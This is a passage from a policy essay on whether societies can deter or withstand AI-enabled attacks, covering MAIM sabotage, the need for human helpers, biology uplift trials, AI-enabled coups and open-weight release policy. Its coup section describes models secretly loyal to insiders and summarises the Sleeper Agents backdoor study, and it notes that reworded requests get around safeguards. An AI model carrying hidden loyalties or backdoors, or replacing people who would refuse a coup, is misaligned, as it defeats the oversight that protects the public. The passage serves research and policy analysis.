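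**An attacker with nothing to lose** cannot be deterred, even if everyone knows who he is. If he cares so little about punishment that it counts as a loss of only 5 instead of 100, the expected punishment in the example is 2. This is mostly a problem with individuals, because governments nearly always want to survive. But a dictator who expects to lose power and die may stop caring what happens to his country. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and power stations, though Albert Speer and other officials largely did not carry out the order.

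**Nuclear arms** make the threat less believable. After Russia invaded Ukraine, NATO governments knew who was responsible and were together far stronger than Russia. They still refused to send their own forces to fight, largely because they feared a nuclear war. If nuclear arms cut the chance of a serious response in the example from 50% to 5%, the expected punishment is 4. A nuclear state may therefore be able to carry out attacks for which any other state would be invaded. Nuclear arms can also protect a victim that has them, so the most exposed countries are those with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

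These limits affect how well the counter-action argument applies to states. Zuckerberg's reassurance about crime and terrorism depends on police and armies being stronger than the people they pursue. NATO was stronger than Russia by most measures, but its members still decided that using their full strength would be worse than holding back.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Most of the responses so far came after an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers how states might act earlier. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival states will deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI, because each can sabotage the others' projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual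 assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

If one country seems close to building an AI that could overpower everyone else, its rivals have a strong reason to interfere. They would be at that country's mercy if the project succeeded, and if it failed, an AI that escaped control could endanger them too. They could start by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then attack a data centre's computers, power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. A government that expects this has less reason to try to build such an AI.

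Hendrycks and his co-authors deny calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, and suggesting how to keep it stable. Their suggestions include making clear which steps would follow which provocations, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections so that countries don't mistake an ordinary AI project for a bid for power.

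MAIM avoids some of the problems that spoiled the response to Iraq and Syria, since it needs no Security Council vote and not much of a coalition. Sabotage, like an anti-missile battery, is a best-shot good, meaning that one success is enough. One capable rival with a strong motive could therefore protect all the others, even if they contribute nothing. That rival would mostly be protecting itself, so its motive is likely to last.

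There is little evidence about sabotaging AI projects, but countries have sabotaged nuclear ones. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel probably made, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Neither attack started a major war. But Iraq responded by moving to a larger and more secret programme, and Iran soon replaced its centrifuges.

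*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a similar doubt about MAIM. It considers deterrence promising, especially if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a bid for dominance is close, but finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently. A temporary delay could still help. At the extremely fast rate of progress in the earlier example, a laboratory with 5% of the world's compute needed a lead of about six weeks to outweigh everyone else, so sabotage that set it back two months would remove the danger for a while. Delay helps less if both sides sabotage each other, because both slow down and the gap between them may stay the same. *Against racing to AGI* counts this mutual slowdown as a benefit because it would give people more time to make AI safe.

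*Against racing to AGI* also objects that deterrence risks military escalation. The risk grows if AI companies have good security, because rivals who couldn't hack or secretly sabotage a project could threaten it only with missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Security that protects the public from thieves could therefore leave a rival government to choose between bombing an AI laboratory and accepting its dominance. Building data centres in remote places would reduce deaths in such an attack, but a nuclear state might still retaliate.

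Another difficulty is that MAIM requires a government to act before anything has happened, on its best guess about a rival's intentions, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens a response to a nuclear attack that everybody can see. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether the computers inside are designing medicines or weapons, and an improvement in algorithms may leave no visible sign. A government therefore risks starting a war over a harmless project if it acts without certainty, or acting too late if it waits.

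Inspections are the best reply to this, because they let governments see what a project is doing instead of guessing at intentions. But they require governments to let rivals examine their most valuable technology, and Syria shows how much an inspected country can hide. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that deterrence does not require certainty. If a government thinks there is even a 30% chance that its rivals will find out about and destroy a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it may decide not to risk the money. That is reasonable as far as money goes, but a government that expects permanent dominance if it succeeds might accept much worse odds.

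MAIM also gives little protection to countries that can't sabotage other countries' AI projects. They depend on the leading powers to keep one another in check, but those powers might make a deal instead. If the United States and China agreed to share control of the most powerful AI, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other, and no third country could easily stop them.

The threat works only while there is something to destroy. A huge data centre is hard to hide or move, but people can copy a finished model in hours and store the copies in many countries. Bombing the data centre afterwards would reduce how many copies its owner could run, but it would not remove the model. A rival state's missiles would have no useful target against a small group that has downloaded a model and needs only a few computers to run it.

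## Whether an attacker can manage without other people's help

A small group with a downloaded model offers an army few targets, but it may still need chemists, suppliers, landlords and drivers. Any of them can refuse, leave or call the police. LeCun relied on this when he argued that terrorists could not gather enough processors, money and talent without somebody noticing. If every way of doing great harm requires many people's help, those people can stop an attack before it happens, even when nobody has built a countermeasure for the weapon.

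### More powerful weapons and more people

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that an attacker would need other people's help. He relies mainly on an argument by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon. A larger team has more ties to ordinary society, so there are more people who might object or talk. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, reports Pinker's view that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots.

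Kelly wrote in *Myth of the Lone Villain* (The Technium, 2012, later updated) that he could not find anyone who, working alone, had killed more than several hundred people, whether with fire, poison or machine guns. He notes that the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each, and fewer per person if the count includes those who planned and paid for the attack. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people to build the atomic bombs, which by his figures killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, or about one to three for each worker.

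These ratios don't separate the work of inventing a weapon from the work of using it. The 130,000 workers also built the factories that could make more bombs, and a crew of 12 dropped the one on Hiroshima. The more copies of a weapon a factory makes, the fewer workers each attack needs, and a disease copies itself without any workers.

Helpers also need to know what they are helping with before they can refuse. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 others on board. Thousands of people had designed, built and maintained the aircraft, but they thought they were working for an airline, so they had no reason to object.

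Kelly accepts that somebody could invent a weapon that lets one person kill thousands, but he thinks social pressure would keep the money and the engineers away from it. He also points out that a lone scientist would find it hard to test a lethal disease without killing himself or his family. By contrast, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that guns, explosives and malicious software all become more harmful as technology improves, so one attacker or a small group can do more damage than before.

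Kelly is right that secrecy gets harder as a group grows. If each helper has an independent 5% chance of informing on a plot, three helpers keep the secret 86% of the time, ten keep it 60%, and 100 keep it less than 1%. But plotters choose helpers who agree with them and threaten those who waver, so the chance per person may be far below 5%. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected and told British intelligence about it, but not until 1989.

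### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted in 2002 that one case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that it would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause such a disaster, and he worried about individuals with the mindset of computer virus writers as well as organised terrorists. In 2017 Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

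Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a disease. He could find only two successful biological attacks by terrorists. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill with contaminated food but killed no one, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, but the two men agreed that a natural pandemic would not count. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees postponed the decision because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021), a commentary in The Star that June, already declared Rees the winner.

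In 2022 Pinker and Rees agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley objected that these agencies would never take a position, so Rees would lose a bet he had probably won. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker explained that he and Rees had borrowed the rule from the forecasting site Metaculus, and he agreed that his winning did not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at about 60%, so he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. Rees also thought the odds had moved toward a leak.

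Official bodies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June, WHO's scientific advisers said the available evidence favoured a jump from animals, though they could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the necessary data.

Whichever is true, the outcome is little evidence of whether an attacker needs helpers, because the bet combined terrorism with accidents. If the virus did leak, the people at the institute were doing research that they and their funders considered useful, and nobody had asked them to help kill anyone. Refusal and informing are much weaker protection against a danger that the people involved do not recognise.

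### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better test because it wanted to kill on a huge scale and had plenty of help. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and perhaps 30,000 in Russia. Its members included trained chemists, physicists and doctors, and estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion.

Aum's biological weapons failed. The cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax between 1990 and 1995, but there is no good evidence that it made anyone in the public ill. The anthrax came from a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, counting victims who died years later, and injured thousands. A month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh, who had one main accomplice, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with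 a truck bomb.

This supports Pinker's view that exotic weapons are difficult even for a rich organisation with scientists. It gives less support to the idea that helpers will refuse. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that the cult's leaders easily drew other senior members into violence, and persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. One member did apparently sabotage an attack. According to Kyle Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (1999), the man who was supposed to fill several briefcases with botulinum toxin for the Tokyo subway had qualms and used something harmless instead. The cult still attacked the subway with sarin five days later.

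A former member had also informed on the cult. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was acting against Aum, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers left the cult a few months later and anonymously sent the police a map showing where the baby was buried. The police searched but found nothing, and did not recover the bodies until 1995.

The police missed other chances. After the Matsumoto attack they concentrated on a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was in a coma from it. Villagers near Aum's compound complained of foul smells that July, and soil tests there later found traces of sarin production. Several regional forces each held part of the evidence. Police were also wary of investigating a legally recognised religion, partly because the pre-war government had persecuted religious groups. They eventually planned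 a large raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult expected it and attacked the subway two days earlier to disrupt the investigation.

Even this weak pressure may have saved many lives. Aum had destroyed much of its sarin in January, after a newspaper reported the soil tests, and had to make a new batch quickly for the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues concluded that the mere expectation of police action had badly disrupted Aum's weapons programmes. Pinker can fairly cite this as evidence that surveillance works. But the cult's incompetence protected Tokyo at least as much as its members' consciences did, and an AI that gives good technical advice would make up for incompetence.

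### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI publicly investigated Steven Hatfill, a scientist who turned out to be innocent and later received a $5.8 million settlement. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the attacker. He was an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and had killed himself a week earlier.

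If the FBI is right, Ivins worked alone. A scientific panel concluded in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, and because Ivins was dead, no court tested the rest of the evidence. Nobody seems to have refused him or informed on him in time, because his job already gave him the training, the equipment and the bacteria. He still depended on the many people who had built that laboratory to protect the public.

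The letters do fit Kelly's claim about numbers, since one expert with excellent resources killed five people. His choice of weapon limited the deaths, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Rees most fears an expert who chooses a contagious disease, such as a loner who thinks there are too many people on Earth and does not care who catches it. He and Pinker agree that governments and terrorists with definite aims have a reason not to use such a disease, because they can't control where it spreads.

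### What a quiet record can show

Nobody has killed a million people with a biological attack in peacetime. Pinker argued in his bet that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, it probably won't happen.

Fifty years without such an attack is strong evidence against a high annual risk. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of no attack in that time would have been only about 0.5%. But at 1% a year it would have been about 61%, so it is hard to tell from the record whether the risk is 1% or much smaller. A 1% annual risk of an attack that kills a million people comes to an average of 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify spending a lot on prevention.

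Pinker accepts part of this in an essay adapted from his book. He writes that estimates for very rare events mostly express the confidence of whoever makes them, and that past data can't calibrate the risk of extreme events. He concludes that people shouldn't trust frightening estimates, which attract attention because they sound serious. His example is the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived. But if past data can't calibrate the risk, they also can't show that it is negligible.

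The objection that only survivors can study their own history does not weaken the record here, because an attack that killed a million people would leave billions to record it. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, raises this objection in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*.

Torres also quotes a passage from Pinker's earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that explains why small attacks are much more common than large ones. A longer and more elaborate plot can do exponentially more damage, but its chance of success shrinks exponentially. For example, if each extra stage of preparation doubled the number of people a plot could kill but halved its chance of success, a plot with ten extra stages could kill 1,024 times as many people as one with none, but would be only 1/1,024 as likely to succeed.

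In that example, large and small plots do equal harm on average because the two effects cancel. If AI replaced some of the people who might make mistakes or inform, and only 30% of plots then failed at each stage, 2.8% would get through all ten stages, 29 times as many as before. The largest plots would then do most of the harm. Pinker's main reason for optimism is the failure rate of past plots, which capable AI might change.

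AI could also increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. If one person in a million is willing to commit mass murder, there are 8,000 such people in the world. If only one in 10,000 of them has the necessary skill, there is probably one capable person or none. If AI raised that share to one in 100, there would be 80. A low number of attacks in the past, when expertise was scarce, would not help us predict this increase.

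### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Pinker worried more about rulers than about lone geniuses. In Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013), he called a state the ultimate weapon of mass destruction, especially under a leader who wants admiration and lacks empathy. A state can mobilise millions of people, but its ruler then depends on them, and any of them might disobey.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, many soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. Within about three hours, 190 members met and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out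 their orders half-heartedly.

One person's refusal is seldom enough to stop an attack. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other officers to lead the troops, and in early June the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

People may also obey even when they would face little penalty for refusing. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted the offer at once. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

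Mass refusal works better. In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is because more people will join a peaceful campaign, including friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, which makes those soldiers and officials less willing to use force. If they stop obeying, the ruler may have to give way.

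The comparison is observational. People may choose peaceful methods where they already expect the government to be restrained, and the data leave out movements that a ruler crushed before they grew large enough to count. But governments can usually outgun armed rebellions too, so the greater success of the unarmed campaigns is still striking.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Violent campaigns succeeded even less often, about 8% of the time. Recent nonviolent movements were smaller, averaging 1.3% of the population at their peak, compared with 2.7% in the 1990s. They also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, and governments had become better at dividing and discrediting them.

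A ruler facing mass protests may have other people to call on, as Bahrain's did in 2011. A very large share of the country's mostly Shia population joined protests against the Sunni monarchy. The security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many foreign recruits, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more troops and police. Few of these men had relatives among the protesters. The uprising failed, although Chenoweth had earlier found that campaigns that large almost always win.

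### Whether AI can replace skilled helpers

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has worked on AI, defines a "recipe for ruin" in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) as simple, inexpensive instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today, but expects scientists to find some eventually and thinks superintelligent AI would speed this up. He admits that he is relying largely on intuition. Such a recipe would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and Kelly's argument would fail because an attacker would not need a team.

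Even without such a recipe, AI could replace some of the team. The best experiment on this so far took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported the results in February 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading AI models of the time or the internet alone. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

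| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to completion of the core sequence, which the researchers had chosen as their main measure before they began. The percentages correspond to four people with AI and five without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

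This is evidence against the claim that AI had already turned novices into virologists by mid-2025. It suggests that practical skill was still hard to learn from a screen, as Pinker and Kelly would expect. But so few people finished that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested beginners, who may gain less from technical advice than a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, and an attacker could keep trying for years.

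*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, reports a more worrying result from difficult biology problems that novices solved on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The two studies are compatible if AI is much better at supplying knowledge than laboratory skill. A plot that needs both would still require someone with laboratory experience, but perhaps one such person instead of five.

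Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 ones. The null result therefore comes from models that are more than a year out of date. A newer trial might find the same thing, because better answers do not give a novice manual skill. But better models could also use a camera feed to correct a novice's mistakes as they happen, which is closer to what an experienced colleague does.

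Kelly concedes in The Technium that superhuman AI may one day do the work of the villain's hundreds of assistants, but argues that society could use the same AI to identify and block him. This may be true, but society would lose the independent protection that the villain's need for helpers was supposed to provide. Safety would again depend on whether defence takes no more resources than attack and whether it comes in time.

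### Whether AI can replace soldiers and officials

A ruler's dependence on other people could disappear in the same way. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. Coups have always needed soldiers to take part or stand aside, and dictators have needed officials to run the government and workers to run the economy. If AI can do all these jobs, those people can no longer stop a coup or a dictator by refusing to cooperate. The argument is about systems much more capable than today's, including robots that can fight.

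One of their three mechanisms is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state could order the army to replace soldiers with machines that obey him personally, perhaps in the name of efficiency or during an emergency. If he then told the machines to close the legislature, they would not move slowly the way Yoon's soldiers did.

Loyalty could also be secret. A few people at an AI company could train a model that seems to follow the law but serves them when it matters. If companies use that model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments might put those successors in charge of weapons without knowing about it. Part of this is already technically possible. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a model trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard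 safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

The other mechanism is exclusive access. The leaders of one company or government project might have much better AI than anyone else and keep it to themselves. They could set the equivalent of millions of experts to work on strategy, hacking, persuasion and new weapons, without recruiting human experts who might object. Kokotajlo and Buterin worried about this kind of private lead, but here it also removes the need for accomplices.

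Davidson and his co-authors think the same people might use several of these methods. A president could gain exclusive access to an advanced system, use it to plan a takeover, and rely on loyal machines to carry it out. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions because everyone else waited to see who would win, so he would not need to defeat the whole army.

Robots still need people to build, fuel and repair them. An army would also probably switch to robots gradually, which would give legislators and officers time to object. Davidson and his co-authors would reply that each step could look reasonable at the time, and that the last people able to stop the process might not realise that nobody could stop it after them.

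The safeguards they propose would restore the power to refuse, both in AI systems and in the organisations that run them. Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Outside experts should audit models for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from tampering with training. No company leader should be able to use the most powerful systems without oversight, and developers should share those capabilities with several independent institutions, so that each can check the others. Governments should write the same conditions into their contracts, let legislatures and courts supervise how officials use AI, and buy military systems from more than one supplier.

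Trained refusal could prove more dependable than human refusal. A machine has no family for a dictator to threaten and no career to protect, and it could have refused at Józefów without fearing what the other men would think. But copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. A general who orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that any of them might refuse, whereas a method that makes one copy of a model obey would probably work on all 10,000. Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk only if they don't all build on the same model.

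The safeguards also need support from the people they would restrain. A president who already controls a loyal robot army has no reason to accept an audit. Most politicians and company leaders do not yet know who would control such an army, so each still has a selfish reason to prevent anyone from gaining that control.

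## What the argument implies for access to AI and spending on defence

People who broadly agree that the rest of society is usually stronger than an attacker still disagree about whether to publish a dangerous model now, later or never. This is because they differ on how much defenders have to do before release and whether defenders will do it in time.

| Policy | Who gets a dangerous capability | What has to go right |
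|---|---|---|
| Wide release | Everyone, as soon as the model is ready | Defenders use it at least as well as attackers do |
| Wide release with investment in defence | Everyone, while others pay for protection | People build the defences before a disaster |
| Defenders first | Selected defenders, then everyone | Defenders finish their work during the head start |
| Lasting restriction | A few approved users | Hardly anyone else can build or steal it |

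### Wide release

Zuckerberg argues in the Meta essay that giving people cybersecurity capabilities is how society will secure the "long tail" of systems, including the clinics and small businesses that specialists rarely look after. He also worries that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead.

He does want defenders to have some head start. He proposes that leading labs give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers who can find and fix flaws, so that this work begins before training ends. He has also said that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release meets them.

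Sharing unfinished models is a good idea because it gives defenders time without making the public wait. But the finished model may have abilities that the earlier version lacked, and defenders may still be fixing flaws when the finished model is ready. PHP's developers, for example, needed about two months to write one difficult fix. Zuckerberg accepts that a longer delay may be safer when American laboratories are well ahead, but he is reluctant to make delay a general rule.

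Much of the industry shares his opposition to restrictions. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. The signatories conceded that open weights carry distinct risks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most signatories have a business interest in open models, and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese ones.

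Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposed a blanket ban (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that Anthropic's statement supported open models without dangerous capabilities. He adds that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so this position may soon amount to opposing the best open models.

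The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recommends that governments regulate "conduct, not code", which means pursuing people who misuse a model instead of banning the model. This approach suits fraud much better than an attack that kills thousands of people before anyone can prosecute the attackers.

### Wide release with investment in defence

Vitalik Buterin also wants AI to be widely available, but he doesn't expect availability alone to produce enough protection. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and to prefer protections that don't require anyone to hand over power. Good ventilation in a school, for example, protects pupils regardless of who is in government.

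Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation support each other. Where attacking is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest takes control, or to accept a protector who never gives up power. People who want power to stay spread out therefore have a reason to make defence easier. He criticises those who distribute AI without working on defence, because they may avoid one dictator and still end up with a catastrophe or a different dictator.

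He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, so the disease spreads slowly from the start. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket testers detect it. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. The story assumes equipment that few people own, but most of the protection in it is in place before anybody knows there is an attack.

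Buterin would also make more people legally responsible for harm. Victims could sue an AI's developers or the companies that run it, as well as its users, since some users are too poor to pay or too hard to find. He suggests that owners of equipment could also be liable if an AI took it over to cause a catastrophe. A water company that might lose such a lawsuit would have a stronger reason to install software updates.

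If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might need a weekly signature from each of three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to switch off only a rival's chips. He would leave consumer hardware alone, so this could slow the development of new models but would not stop an attacker from running a small one at home.

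Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restricting AI companies relies on a single barrier, which could fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models. Defences in hospitals, laboratories and software companies are unlikely to fail at once, and they work whichever model the attacker uses.

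Their best example is software that searches for flaws automatically. It has been better than people at finding them for years, and anyone could download it, yet it came to be used mainly for defence. But a skilled person is usually still needed to turn a flaw into an attack, whereas the latest AI models can both find flaws and exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

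They also explain why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to work together, which they think the American federal government does badly, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. This difficulty is the main weakness of their policy, because if governments can't organise the defences, the public gets the dangerous capability without the protection.

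### Defenders first

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, would use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes the most advanced AI of the moment from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner hack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the most advanced AI because it remains expensive to build. But a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, and within a couple of years a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop.

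She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch just a few large facilities at first, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI from terrorists to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

Toner calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers by predicting a capability before it arrives. Suppose researchers realise in January that a private model will have a dangerous ability by June and an open-weight model will have it by September. Defenders who start in January have eight months to prepare, while those who wait until June have three.

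Eight months is long enough to write many software patches or buy respirators, but probably not to clean the air in most of a country's buildings. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. She doesn't claim that her strategy will definitely work, but she thinks it is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access forever.

OpenAI tried a version of this policy in 2026. In August it said its unreleased Astra model might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that could not meet stricter controls. OpenAI also divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models for tasks such as analysing malicious software, while Daybreak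 Red adds a specialised model that refuses risky requests less often (Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced it would release Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking ability. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company was being especially cautious after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

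The public loses much less from the withholding of one function than from the withholding of the whole model. An accountant, for example, loses little if Astra refuses to write an attack program. But the limit lasts only as long as Astra's safeguards hold. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that carefully worded requests can get around many safeguards, and that thieves could steal a model's weights.

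OpenAI's partners in Daybreak include Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and IBM, which use the models to protect their customers. The PHP episode suggests that choosing such partners is sensible, because companies that looked after many people's computers did best. But this choice doesn't help a clinic that has no such supplier. Defenders also need people to repair the flaws they find, and Project Glasswing had too few.

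### Lasting restriction

Some capabilities may be too dangerous to release even after a delay. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors want to indefinitely deny terrorists AI that could help them cause a catastrophe. In a reply to them, Toner describes their plan as tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into models.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a test for when restrictions are worth their cost. The case is strongest when later defences are inadequate, the possible harm is large, and the restriction barely affects legitimate users. They express the trade-off as a product of two ratios, which in simplified form is:

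(harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of benefit lost)

A restriction does more good than harm if the harm it prevents, divided by the benefit it blocks, is above 1. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a year and $100 million of benefit. A filter that stops 90% of the harm and 3% of the benefit prevents $9 million of harm and blocks $3 million of benefit, a ratio of 3. A cruder filter that stops 50% of the harm and 10% of the benefit prevents $5 million of harm and blocks $10 million of benefit, a ratio of 0.5, so the public would be better off without it.

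Programs that design drugs are good candidates for restriction. In 2021 two researchers changed one program's scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Running on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed over 40,000 toxins within a few hours and predicted that some were deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through a service that blocks very toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who need those results to develop antidotes.

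Anderljung and Hazell's test gives less support to blocking fraudulent emails, because a model can't easily distinguish them from ordinary marketing. They would mostly rely on tracing the emails and investigating users who keep producing suspicious ones.

The researchers in the toxin experiment used public data and software, so a restriction would not stop a skilled chemist from building his own program. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do this. They also think controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more. Much of Toner's objection doesn't apply to these controls, because cheaper computing doesn't make a banned ingredient easier to buy. Zuckerberg also supports limits on dangerous materials, so even advocates of open models can accept this kind of lasting restriction.

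### A framework for adapting

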